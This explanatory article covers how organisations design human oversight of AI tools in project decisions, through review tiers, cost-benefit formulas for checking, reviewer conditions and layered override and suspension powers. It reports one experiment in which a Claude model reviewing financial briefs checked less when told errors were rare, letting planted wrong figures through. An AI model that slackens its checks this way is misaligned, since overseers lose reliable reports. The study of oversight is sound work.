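# Designing Human Oversight of AI in Project Decisions

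## Projects, their decision-makers and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI in project decisions means that people monitor AI tools and can intervene when a tool's output might do harm. Organisations use these tools to forecast a project's cost and finish date, list its risks, suggest who should work on it, rank competing proposals and draft progress reports. Some tools also change schedules or assign tasks themselves. To set up oversight, an organisation chooses which outputs a person must examine, gives that person the time and authority to change them, limits what the tool may do alone, and later checks whether the arrangement catches mistakes.

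*Beyond replacement* (Mariani and Mancini, 2025) reports general agreement in the literature that there are few documented cases of AI being used in project management. Much of the evidence on how people supervise AI comes instead from forecasting studies, laboratory experiments and other workplaces, and how far it applies to projects is a matter of judgement.

### Who decides in a project

The Teal Book, a handbook from the UK's Government Project Delivery, defines a project as "a unique, temporary management environment, undertaken in stages" that exists to meet one or more business objectives. Building a flood barrier is a project, but operating it afterwards is not. An organisation's portfolio consists of its projects and the other work that serves its objectives. A portfolio has no fixed end and usually draws on annual budgets, so when one project holds money in reserve, other projects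 cannot spend it.

The project sponsor answers for the project's business case and results. UK departments call this person the senior responsible owner. Government Project Delivery advises that a project should have only one, and that this person should not also manage the project, because the two roles conflict. The project manager runs the work day to day and answers to the sponsor. A steering committee, which the Teal Book calls a "project board", supports the sponsor. Some committees only advise, while others settle certain matters by consensus or majority vote. An organisation needs to know which kind it has before it can say who may reject an AI forecast that reaches the committee.

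Two other groups matter for oversight. The project management office (PMO) sets methods, collects data and reports across the organisation's projects. It often chooses the management software too, so it is a likely place for an AI tool to be used first. The second group, independent assurance reviewers, examines a project from outside its management line. Government Project Delivery, in *Governance and management*, explains that senior leaders need this review because they "cannot see and check everything for themselves", yet they answer for the outcome.

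These roles meet at the gate review, the scheduled decision on whether a project may proceed to its next stage. Government Project Delivery, in *Programme and project life cycles*, describes a gate as a decision about the future. After an assurance review, the decision-makers ask whether the work is still needed, its outcomes are still feasible, the team can manage the risks, money and staff are available, and a detailed plan exists for at least the next stage. If satisfied, they release funds for that stage only. Some large commitments, such as a major contract, fall between gates and need a similar decision.

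An AI forecast may already be a line in the business case by the time of a gate review. If the project manager accepted it weeks earlier and nobody recorded where it came from, the people releasing the money cannot tell it apart from a figure that an experienced estimator worked out by hand. Someone has to examine the AI's output when it first arrives, and the record of that examination has to be kept with the figure.

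### What AI tools do in projects

Mariani and Mancini distinguish three kinds of AI. Analytical AI finds patterns in data and produces forecasts or priorities. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, produces new text and other content. Agentic AI acts with some autonomy in a defined environment. Project tools often combine these kinds, so sorting the uses by the decision each one affects is more useful.

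| Decision | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and date forecasts | Costs and task durations from past projects; current spending and progress | A cost or finish date, often with a probability | The project manager revises the plan; the sponsor and steering committee decide on extra money or time |
| Risk lists | Project documents, meeting transcripts, records of earlier problems | Risks, sometimes with likelihoods and suggested responses | The project manager, who gives each risk an owner |
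| Staffing | Task descriptions, skills, workloads | A proposed person or team | The project manager or a team manager |
| Portfolio ranking | Costs, benefits and risks of competing proposals | An ordered list | The portfolio's director or board |
| Status reports | Task records, charts, messages | A summary of progress, with warnings | The PMO, the sponsor and the steering committee |
| Actions by agents | A goal or rule, plus access to project software | A changed record, a new task, a sent message | The agent itself; people may see the result only afterwards |

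Forecasting has the longest record of AI use in projects. Fitzsimmons, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 293,263 tasks from 302 completed UK infrastructure projects. The model predicts how far each task will depart from its planned duration, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates the schedule many times with varying durations to produce a spread of finish dates. A planner can use such a spread to find the P80 forecast, the date (or cost) that the project has an 80% chance of meeting. On ten randomly chosen projects, the method predicted delays 54.4% more accurately than an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. The test was small, and all the training data came from one country's infrastructure projects.

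Public works offices already use tools of this type. *Artificial intelligence*, an article from the UK's Association for Project Management, describes how the consultancy Oxford Global Projects worked with Hong Kong's Development Bureau on an early-warning system that examines a project's spending year by year. Unusually, the average project in Hong Kong cost 15% less than forecast, which tied up money that could have paid for other projects, while about one in ten needed extra funds. *AI in action*, a report on the system, records that some flagship projects overran badly enough to embarrass the government. The bureau's circular of 4 March 2026, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology*, has since set requirements for adopting AI in certain capital works consultancies with an estimated price above 15 million Hong Kong dollars.

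AI tools for risk lists, staffing and reports rely mainly on language models. *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* (Anghel and Cioara, 2026) describes a system by Chen and colleagues that transcribes meeting audio, identifies problems and suggests remedies from a library of good practice. Another system, by Dhruva and colleagues, proposes a priority and a team for each incoming request, while a separate statistical model forecasts how long the task will take. Commercial software has similar features. Asana uses workload and deadline patterns to flag tasks at risk, and monday.com summarises progress and suggests new timelines when dependencies between tasks change.

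Research on these uses is at an early stage. Anghel and Cioara screened 242 records and kept 30 studies. In most of these, researchers simply prompted a general-purpose model, usually one from OpenAI's GPT family. In one study, by Barcaui and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a project plan with broad coverage and a consistent format, while a human project manager applied more judgement to the particular situation. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models can write, but it suggests that they may also lack knowledge of the project that nobody has written down.

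There is less evidence on the use of AI in portfolio ranking. Mariani and Mancini place it among the more qualitative uses, where recent publications predict that AI will support people, while some authors expect it to replace them in quantitative and repetitive tasks. The 32 European project managers on their panel expected analytical AI to change how they carry out their tasks but not to replace them. These are expectations rather than observed effects, and the panel members were recruited through personal referral.

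AI has also entered independent assurance, which checks everyone else's figures. The UK government's tool Scout reads a project's documents, which can run to thousands of pages, against assurance criteria and highlights areas for reviewers to pursue. Apolitical's *The Teal Book wins HM Treasury's Innovation of the Year award* reports that in early tests the tool was 92.5% accurate and halved the time needed for document analysis. Government Project Delivery now calls the tool Assure Assist, considers it ready for reviews of the government's largest projects, and explains that the accuracy figure refers to identifying appropriate lines of enquiry. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish concerns the tool raised needlessly from concerns it missed. Missed concerns are worse here, because a reviewer who trusts the list may never open the document that contains the problem.

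### How many project professionals use AI

In April 2026, APM published a survey of 1,000 UK project professionals, run with the polling company Censuswide. Of these, 27% said AI was "fully embedded" in their workflows. The figures by use were 25% for forecasting project outcomes, 24% for decision support, 23% for administrative work such as summarising documents, 22% each for risk forecasting and for reports and dashboards, 21% each for resource allocation and research, and 18% for task scheduling. APM gives no figure for portfolio ranking or agents.

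The figures by use are hard to interpret because APM does not make clear whether they are shares of all 1,000 respondents or only of the 27%. The number of people using AI for forecasting could therefore be 250 or about 68. APM's commentary adds to the doubt because it describes technology as the leading sector for adoption, yet 23% of respondents in that sector reported fully embedded AI, compared with 28% in construction.

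The survey is self-reported, so it can show what people believe they use and how they feel about it, but not whether the forecasts were right, whether anyone checked them, or whether a decision changed as a result. Respondents also decided for themselves what "fully embedded" meant, and some may not have known that their scheduling software contains AI. Similarly, 92% were confident that their skills fit an AI-enabled workplace, but nobody tested those skills. The survey is decent evidence that AI has reached ordinary project work in several industries, but very weak evidence about how well people supervise it.

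### Advice, action and oversight

Most of the outputs in the table above are recommendations, which a person may accept, change or reject. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a series of actions in other software to reach a goal. The same model can work either way. For example, a scheduling tool may show the project manager a new finish date and wait for approval, or it may enter the date in the plan and notify the suppliers. A wrong date that needs approval can do harm only once someone accepts it, whereas one the tool enters itself is already in the plan, and perhaps in a supplier's schedule, before anyone checks it.

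Government Project Delivery distinguishes approval, which means decision-makers find a document acceptable, from authorisation, which gives someone permission to do something, usually within limits. Decision-makers who accept an AI-drafted plan have approved it, but an AI agent also needs authorisation to carry it out. An organisation that gives the agent system access without noticing this difference has authorised it by default.

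*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight. The framework, which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that the organisation has assigned the job and trained someone to do it, so a manager who happens to notice an odd forecast is not exercising oversight. Gaube and colleagues also expect the work to be distributed, often in layers, across several people and parts of an organisation.

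Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Signing every forecast would not count unless it changed what happened. They describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, people detect wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. At the highest, called appropriate reliance, people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, and the person and the AI may do better together than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but with no real means of doing so.

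The framework separates the task layer, where people use the AI to get work done, from the oversight layer, where people watch over that use. In a project, a manager who uses a forecast to plan next month's work belongs to the task layer, and a PMO analyst whose job is to check those forecasts belongs to the oversight layer. The boundary is not always clear. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the radiologist who reads the AI's flags is a user, but they also give a radiologist correcting an AI-written report as an example of oversight. Projects can deal with this by recording who is checking what, because job titles don't show this.

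### What the profession asks for

The Project Management Institute (PMI), a US-based professional body with members worldwide, released its first standard on AI, *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management* (2026), on 9 June 2026. PMI (2026) calls it the first global standard for applying AI in professional project work, and says that human-in-the-loop oversight is part of every stage. The 275-page standard has eight guiding principles and five areas of practice. Its topics include how teams review AI outputs, what they should escalate, and when to accept or override a recommendation.

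In *The New AI Standard*, Kathleen Walch (2026), who directs PMI's work with the AI community, says that effective oversight requires an organisation to fix the points at which human judgement is mandatory, define escalation paths for uncertain or incomplete outputs, make clear who is accountable for each decision that AI informs, and build in feedback so that the process improves. She contrasts this with the common practice of checking an output because it is about to go out or because it seems questionable. A check that relies on an output seeming questionable can miss a wrong forecast that looks ordinary.

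These requirements are sensible but general. Walch gives no rule for how large a change in forecast cost should trigger a review, or how many recommendations one person can examine properly. PMI drew on its practitioners' experience to write the standard, so it is a good record of what the profession thinks it should do, but this does not show whether projects that follow it make fewer costly mistakes.

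Kocet and Vrečko (2026), in *From Traditional to AI-Augmented Project Management*, argue that every established way of running projects, whether it plans everything in advance or adapts in short cycles, assumes that people make the decisions and that responsibility can be traced to them. Once an algorithm influences which risks a manager sees and which options look best, it has partly shaped the decision before the manager signs it off. They propose "AI-augmented project governance", in which people keep formal accountability while algorithms help to shape the inputs to decisions, the perception of risk and the evaluation of performance. Project teams would document what the algorithm contributed and define who oversees it and when a person must step in. Kocet and Vrečko expect this approach to suit large, data-rich projects better than small or highly creative ones.

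Part of this problem predates AI, because sponsors have always relied on figures from estimators, engineers and consultants, and have answered for the results. The Teal Book already calls for each project to define authority limits, decision-making roles and degrees of autonomy, and an organisation could add an AI tool to those definitions without a new theory of governance. The new difficulty is that some models give no explanation that a reviewer can test, whereas a sponsor can ask an estimator to explain a figure and judge the reply. A model can also produce far more figures than an estimator. Kocet and Vrečko state that their framework is conceptual and has no empirical validation. They describe the problem persuasively, but an organisation that adopted their framework would be among the first to test it.

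### An invented public works office

In an invented example, a city's public works office runs 40 projects, including road repairs, drainage schemes and school extensions. Each has a project manager and a sponsor. A small PMO collects the monthly data, and an assurance team outside the office's management reviews each project before its gate. The office has bought an AI tool that issues 200 recommendations a month, an average of five per project. Most are cost and date forecasts, risk lists and staffing proposals. The tool only advises, although its supplier also sells a version that can update the schedules directly.

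One month the tool raises the P80 cost forecast for replacing a culvert, the pipe that carries a stream under a road, from £4.0 million to £4.6 million. The project manager sees the recommendation first. If she accepts it, the new figure goes into the business case, and the sponsor asks for another £600,000 at the next gate review. If the tool is wrong, the extra money goes unused while a school waits for its extension. If the tool is right and she rejects the forecast, the project may run out of money after the road has been dug up.

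## Deciding which recommendations need human review

An organisation that has just bought an AI tool may want someone to check everything it produces. In the public works office, a PMO analyst has 40 hours a month for this work. Suppose a proper check, in which the analyst compares the tool's output with the project's records, takes 20 minutes on average. Checking all 200 monthly recommendations would then take about 67 hours. To finish in 40 hours, the analyst would have to cut the average check to 12 minutes.

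### Why reviewing everything fails

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Beyond that limit, reviewers catch fewer errors because they either skip some outputs or review all of them less thoroughly. The office can cover only 60% of its load. The inequality is a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated, and it was meant for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit work. A project office is better placed because it can reduce the volume, for example by setting the tool not to report changes of less than a week.

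The best evidence on what reviewers do with less time comes from patent examination. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used records of 1.4 million US applications to follow examiners through promotions that cut their hours per application. As an examiner's time fell by roughly half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. Owners generally renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less, which suggests the extra grants were mistakes rather than a correction of earlier strictness.

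An examiner who cannot state a ground for refusal must grant the patent. A project reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a forecast in 12 minutes is in much the same position. Examiners spend about 19 hours on an application, so the effect may differ in size for short reviews, but its direction is probably the same.

*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading rate raises the risk of missed findings by 25%. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that, in a training exercise, readers' accuracy tended to worsen after 50 breast scans in one batch. An analyst who leaves all the month's checks to the last two days may therefore do them worse than one who spreads them out.

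### What one review is worth

If nobody reviews a recommendation, it is wrong with probability q, and an uncaught error costs c. A reviewer catches a share h of the wrong recommendations, the detection rate, and so saves q·h·c on average. The reviewer also changes or rejects a share f of the correct ones, the false-override rate, and each of these wrong overrides costs d. Since a recommendation is correct with probability 1 − q, wrong overrides cost (1 − q)·f·d on average. The review itself costs r. Putting these together:

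Value of a review = q·h·c − (1 − q)·f·d − r

This assumes that a reviewer who catches a mistake also corrects it, because review saves nothing if the reviewer replaces one bad forecast with another.

For example, two recommendations from the office might each have an error rate of 5%, a detection rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 5%. One is to swap two members of staff. The other is a cost forecast that the sponsor will use at a funding gate. Reviewing the staff swap costs £40, which covers 20 minutes of the analyst's time. Reviewing the forecast costs £1,500, which covers two and a half hours of the analyst's time and two days of an outside estimator's.

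| | Staffing swap | Forecast at a funding gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an uncaught error (c) | £2,000 | £200,000 |
| Cost of a wrong override (d) | £500 | £20,000 |
| Cost of the review (r) | £40 | £1,500 |
| Saved by catching errors (q·h·c) | £60 | £6,000 |
| Lost to wrong overrides ((1 − q)·f·d) | £23.75 | £950 |
| Value of the review | −£3.75 | +£3,550 |

The harm from an error, c, is usually less than the sum in the recommendation. If the tool wrongly adds £600,000 to the culvert's forecast, the harm is whatever results from holding that money back from the school extension, not the loss of £600,000.

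The staffing result is too close to zero to show whether review is worthwhile. With an error rate of 5.3% instead of 5%, the review would break even. The forecast result is more robust, since the review would lose money only if the detection rate fell below 24.5%, but that could happen. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which scientific peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. With a detection rate of 25%, the forecast review is worth just £50. An analyst comparing one figure with project records has an easier job than a peer reviewer, but an office shouldn't assume a 60% detection rate until it has planted some mistakes and counted how many its reviewers catch.

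Many tools attach a confidence score to each output, but *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on that score alone to choose what people review. Yorke used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in eight reasonable set-ups to sort 1,200 UK parliamentary questions by topic. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the same score threshold would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs to a person, depending on the set-up. This was partly due to how the software extracted the score, so a newer model would not necessarily fix the problem. Reviewing only the outputs on which the set-ups disagreed would have missed 191 questions where all eight gave the same answer and the human coders had given a different one.

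A better question is whether the reviewer could change a decision that matters. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests ranking cases this way. Across 25 pairings of reader and task, with review limited to fixed shares of cases from 5% to 50%, the ranking gave better average results than two existing methods for passing cases to people. The advantage should shrink where the reader's input rarely changes the decision. If the culvert's budget is already £4.7 million, a reviewer who lowers the forecast from £4.6 million to £4.5 million does not change the funding decision. If the budget is £4.0 million, the same review may determine how much the sponsor requests.

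### How long to check

The formula treats a review as having a fixed length, but in practice a reviewer also decides when to stop looking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models that choice with mathematics the US Navy developed in the 1940s for searching at sea. It measures all losses in minutes, including c, the time someone later loses to a mistake nobody caught. R is the time needed to repair a mistake the reviewer finds, and κ is the average time needed to find a mistake if one is present.

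Lijo makes five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one mistake that matters.
- Each further minute of looking has the same chance of turning up a mistake that the checker has not yet found.
- Repairs always work.
- The checker minimises total expected minutes, including those lost later, given some belief about the error rate.
- The checker decides in advance how long to look, instead of stopping at the first problem.

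In the first minute, the checker finds a mistake with a probability of about q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes, so that minute saves more time than it takes only if q is greater than κ/(c − R). If κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 (a mistake that takes ten hours to undo), the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the tool is wrong less often than that, checking wastes time. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(q/threshold) minutes. That is about 9 minutes for a tool that is wrong 5% of the time and about 16 minutes for one that is wrong 20% of the time.

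Above the threshold, 0.85% of drafts go out with a mistake however good the tool is, because a checker who knows that the tool has improved spends less time looking, which exactly offsets the improvement. An office that buys a more accurate tool should therefore expect to save time but let just as many mistakes through. Making mistakes easier to find does reduce the number that get through, because it lowers κ. Listing the past projects behind a forecast would make its mistakes easier to find.

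Underestimating the tool's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. With these numbers, and a true error rate above about 8.5%, a checker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of what it is saves 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra mistakes. A checker who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

Nobody knows the error rate q in advance, so an office that wants to stop checking first has to show that q is low enough. To be 95% confident that q is below 0.85%, it needs 352 checked drafts of the same kind with no mistakes, or about 560 with one mistake. If 50 of the office's 200 monthly recommendations are staffing proposals, checking 352 of them would take seven months, and the supplier may well have updated the tool by then.

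The only experiment in Lijo's paper used AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs that were either correct or contained one planted wrong figure, and could verify a whole brief with nine lookups. When 30% of the briefs were wrong and the reviewer knew it, no mistake got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Nearly every review checked either everything or nothing, whereas the paper's model predicts that effort varies by degrees. The experiment supports the claim that misplaced trust reduces checking, but only for one AI model, and it gives no evidence about how people check.

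The model also leaves out false alarms, which matter most for small decisions. Without the £23.75 for wrong overrides, the staffing review in the table above would show a gain of £20 instead of a loss of £3.75. An office that used Lijo's threshold alone would review too many small decisions.

The person who checks a recommendation may not be the one who suffers if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who bears the effort of checking, while the institution bears its own losses when the task fails. Such a worker can rationally check too little, even without being biased or lazy. A small difference in checking skill can also abruptly shift a worker from checking carefully to not checking at all. These results are mathematical, but the situation is familiar in projects. The project manager gives up an evening to check a forecast,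 while the sponsor answers for the overrun next year. The PMO, rather than each project manager, should therefore decide which recommendations get a review.

### Sorting planning tasks

*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) sorts planning tasks by two properties. Computational complexity is how much a task relies on processing large amounts of past data. Contextual ambiguity is how much it depends on unwritten knowledge, new dependencies or unstated preferences.

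| Computation | Ambiguity | Examples | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Forecasting a team's pace, routine estimates | AI produces the figure; a person confirms that it fits the current situation |
| High | High | Working out the effects of a change in scope | A person frames the problem; AI models the numbers; they go back and forth |
| Low | Low | Documentation, status reports | AI does the task alone |
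| Low | High | Identifying risks, stating assumptions, planning for contingencies | People lead; AI supplies a first list for them to question |

The sorting is most useful for risk lists, because the risks that matter may depend on facts that no document contains. Such lists look easy to hand over to the AI because they need little computation. Caraeni and colleagues would require the team to write down risks that the AI did not identify. They derived the scheme from a small experiment at one digital agency, with three two-week work periods per planning method, and did not test the four rules separately.

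The main weakness of this sorting is that it ignores the consequences of a mistake. Status reports fall under full automation, but a report that omits a warning can help a failing project pass its gate review. A routine estimate may affect next week's rota or a £5 million contract. The sorting indicates where the tool is likely to be wrong and what kind of human contribution would help, but the review-value formula is still needed to decide whether that contribution is worthwhile.

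### Three tiers

An office can combine the two in three tiers of review. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly asks for more formal and robust oversight of automated decisions about people where the risk is high, and allows lighter approaches where it is lower (EDPS, 2026). The public works office could divide its month as follows.

| Tier | What belongs there | Number a month | Analyst's hours |
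|---|---|---|---|
| Review before use | Forecasts and risk lists that feed a gate review or a major contract | 10, all checked | 25 |
| Review by sample | Staffing swaps, routine updates to forecasts | 150, of which 30 checked | 10 |
| No routine review | Reminders about missing data, changes to the order of a task list | 40, none checked | 0 |

This takes 35 hours and leaves five hours for recommendations that a project manager finds odd and refers for review. The ten important outputs get two and a half hours each, instead of the 12 minutes they would get if the time were divided equally among all outputs. If the law requires a person to review an output, it goes into the top tier regardless of the formula's result.

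*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for appeals against health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. Five of the eleven test cases were clear enough to go ahead with a 10% chance of a human check, and the other six waited for human review. Eleven cases are too few to show that the sorting was safe, but the paper is right that holding every case for review saves the reviewer no work.

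In the sampled tier, recommendations take effect at once, and the analyst later checks a random sample of 30. If the analyst instead picks the ones that look suspicious, the results will overstate the error rate, and if project managers volunteer them, the results will probably understate it. A small PMO loses little by sampling at random rather than using a more elaborate method that sends more of the checks to the kinds of task where the AI is least reliable. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) reports that such a method matched the precision of an even spread with up to 22.7% fewer human checks on synthetic data, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks.

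If all 30 recommendations in a sample are correct, the office can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 9.5%. If a year of such samples, 360 recommendations in all, contains no errors, the limit falls to 0.83%, provided the recommendations are all of one kind and the tool has not changed.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Checking a sample of decisions afterward works only if the office can still reverse the mistakes it finds. Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* takes reversibility into account in its rules for federal decisions about the public. Its four impact levels range from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the higher ones.

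In projects, how easily an AI output can be corrected depends more on timing than on the type of output. The culvert forecast is easy to correct while it sits in a monthly update. Once the sponsor has secured the money, correcting it means reopening a decision, and once the contractor has dug up the road, it may be too late to correct it. The forecast should therefore start in the sampled tier and move to the review-before-use tier when someone copies it into a business case or a contract. Putting all forecasts in one tier and all staffing proposals in another would miss this. A staffing swap can also be hard to undo, for instance if the engineer who leaves the project is the only one who knows the site.

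### Small errors that add up

If each of the 150 recommendations in the sampled tier has a 5% chance of an error that costs £2,000, the expected loss is £15,000 a month. That total alone does not justify reviewing them all. When the errors are unrelated, if reviewing one recommendation costs £3.75 more than it saves, reviewing all 150 costs £562.50 more than it saves.

The case for review changes when errors share a cause. Suppose the tool's cost forecasts run 1% low on all 40 projects, which are worth £2 million each on average. Each forecast is about £20,000 too low, which no reviewer would call wrong, but together they leave the office £800,000 short. Averaging the errors in a sample may reveal the problem where reviewing forecasts one at a time will not, as long as the analyst records the size and direction of each error. Finding the problem also lets the office correct all 40 forecasts,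 so it is worth far more than the c of a single mistake.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the financial pressure on US states to reduce payment errors in SNAP, the food assistance programme. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which can come to hundreds of millions of dollars. An individual error counts once it exceeds a tolerance, which was $56 in 2024. States run two separate kinds of checks. Auditors examine a random sample each month to measure the error rate, while experienced staff check selected cases before payment to catch mistakes.

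Chohlas-Wood simulated several ways of selecting cases for human review. At the median, using a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags that point to a specific discrepancy. The simulation assumed how accurate the flags were, and the flags could not reveal income that an applicant never reported. If a project office used a second AI tool to choose what its analyst reviews, that tool would likewise miss risks that nobody wrote down.

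### Costs that nobody can estimate

Sometimes there is no sensible figure for c. A risk list for the culvert might omit a gas main under the road, and the result could be anything from a day's delay to a death. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that assigns the Canadian impact levels, instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A project office should not copy this, because its least understood outputs would then get the least review.

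HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, offers a better method for benefits that nobody can price. The analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be for the proposal to be worthwhile, then asks whether that figure is likely. The same method works for c. Setting the value of the review to zero gives:

Break-even c = (r + (1 − q)·f·d) / (q·h)

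If reviewing the risk list costs £300 and a wrong override costs £1,000, the earlier rates give a break-even cost of about £11,600. Striking a gas main could cost more than that even before counting injuries, so the list belongs in the top tier. Missing items are harder to spot than wrong ones, so the detection rate may be nearer 30% than 60%. That would raise the break-even cost to about £23,200, which a ruptured main under a city road could still easily exceed.

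## Choosing reviewers and giving them authority

Each month, ten of the public works office's 200 recommendations need checking before anyone uses them. The PMO analyst has time to do this, but the project manager knows the site, the sponsor controls the funding request, and the assurance team has no stake in the project. The office has to decide who should review the recommendations and what that person may do about a forecast that looks wrong.

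### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what results from it.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
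- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom to act.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

An analyst does not meet the first condition if they see that the culvert forecast is wrong but can only leave a comment that nobody has to read. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option". They treat each condition as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough, so an office has to set its own level for each kind of decision.

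| Role | Power to change the outcome | Knowledge | Self-control | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Can change the plan but not the funding | Knows the site, contractor and team best | Checking competes with running the project | May gain from rejecting bad news |
| PMO analyst | None unless the office grants it | Sees all 40 projects but knows no site well | Has 40 hours a month, but the work is repetitive | No stake in one project; may want the PMO's tool to look good |
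| Sponsor | Can hold back or change the business case | Depends on what others report | Has little time for detail | Answers for the result, but usually wants the project to proceed |
| Independent assurer | Usually advises the decision-makers | Skilled at questioning plans; sees the project only at intervals | Has time set aside before each gate | Has the least to gain from either answer |

Nobody in the table meets all four conditions without help, and some gaps are easier to close than others. The office can give the analyst power simply by requiring their sign-off before any top-tier forecast enters a business case. It can't give the analyst the project manager's knowledge of the site, but it can require the project manager to share what is relevant.

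A reviewer's self-control depends partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that an ordinary person's mind wanders. They also warn that a badly designed job may lead people to override outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study that used co-design workshops, recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy. The PMO could let the analyst who checks forecasts also investigate why they go wrong.

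Sterz and colleagues consider competence a means of meeting the four conditions rather than a fifth condition. They suggest training people with real system errors, and they expect expertise in the task to help a reviewer recognise a wrong output. A culvert reviewer should therefore know how to operate the software and how ground conditions affect construction costs. If the analyst doesn't know enough about those costs, the office needs an estimator for that part of the check.

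Sterz and colleagues derived their conditions by argument, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They did not test whether reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a proposed reviewer would fail.

### Three layers of oversight

Managers who already oversee AI do not all define oversight the same way. For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten operational managers in Spain in 2023, whose AI applications included airline fares, hotel prices, bank lending and shop discounts. Their accounts of oversight ranged from making decisions themselves to monitoring results and handling exceptions. They also used oversight to pursue business goals. For example, one hotel marketing manager had an algorithm adjusted because the photographs it chose sold rooms but did not suit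 the brand.

In every case, a person held the oversight role, mainly because the company wanted someone to be accountable. Ten interviews cannot show how common each meaning of oversight is, and none of the managers was describing project work. Still, if an office only asks someone to "oversee the tool", that person may do a different job from the one the office intended.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone watches individual outputs and corrects them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone reviews aggregate results and changes the system, or how people use it, to prevent future harm. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For a monthly cost forecast, real-time oversight only has to happen before someone relies on the figure.

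Their hiring example gives each layer different powers. A hiring manager may ignore the AI's score for one applicant and assess that person independently. A technician watches for shifts in scores across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are matters of fairness. Either of them may stop the scoring module. The public works office could divide its powers similarly.

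| Layer | Who reviews | Who may override | Who may suspend the tool | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: single recommendations | PMO analyst for the top tier and the monthly sample; project manager for the rest | Analyst in the top tier, with appeal to the sponsor; project manager elsewhere | Neither, but both can ask the head of the PMO to do so | The sponsor, if a top-tier forecast changes |
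| Systemic: patterns across the 40 projects | Head of the PMO, using the analyst's records | Head of the PMO, who may correct all forecasts of one type | Head of the PMO | All project managers and sponsors, and the supplier |
| Compliance: law, contracts and office rules | Assurance team, with a legal adviser | Nobody, but the team can demand a new review | The office's director, on the team's advice | Head of the PMO and the sponsors affected |

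The assurance team has no power to override the tool's figure because it would then have to judge its own figure at the gate review. The director can suspend the tool because the head of the PMO, who probably chose it, may be slow to admit that it has failed.

Project managers cannot suspend the tool for everyone because a manager who sees one bad forecast does not know whether the other 39 projects have the same problem. This restriction would be dangerous in some other workplaces. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, controllers may disable a malfunctioning system immediately because a delay could cause an accident. A project office that receives forecasts monthly can usually wait a day for the head of the PMO to decide.

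A suspension can also be partial. In the radiology example, a clinical lead suspends the AI only for the medical conditions affected, then informs the technical team and the supplier. The head of the PMO could stop using the AI's cost forecasts for drainage schemes but keep using its staffing proposals. Someone would then have to estimate the drainage costs by hand, so the office should name that person in advance.

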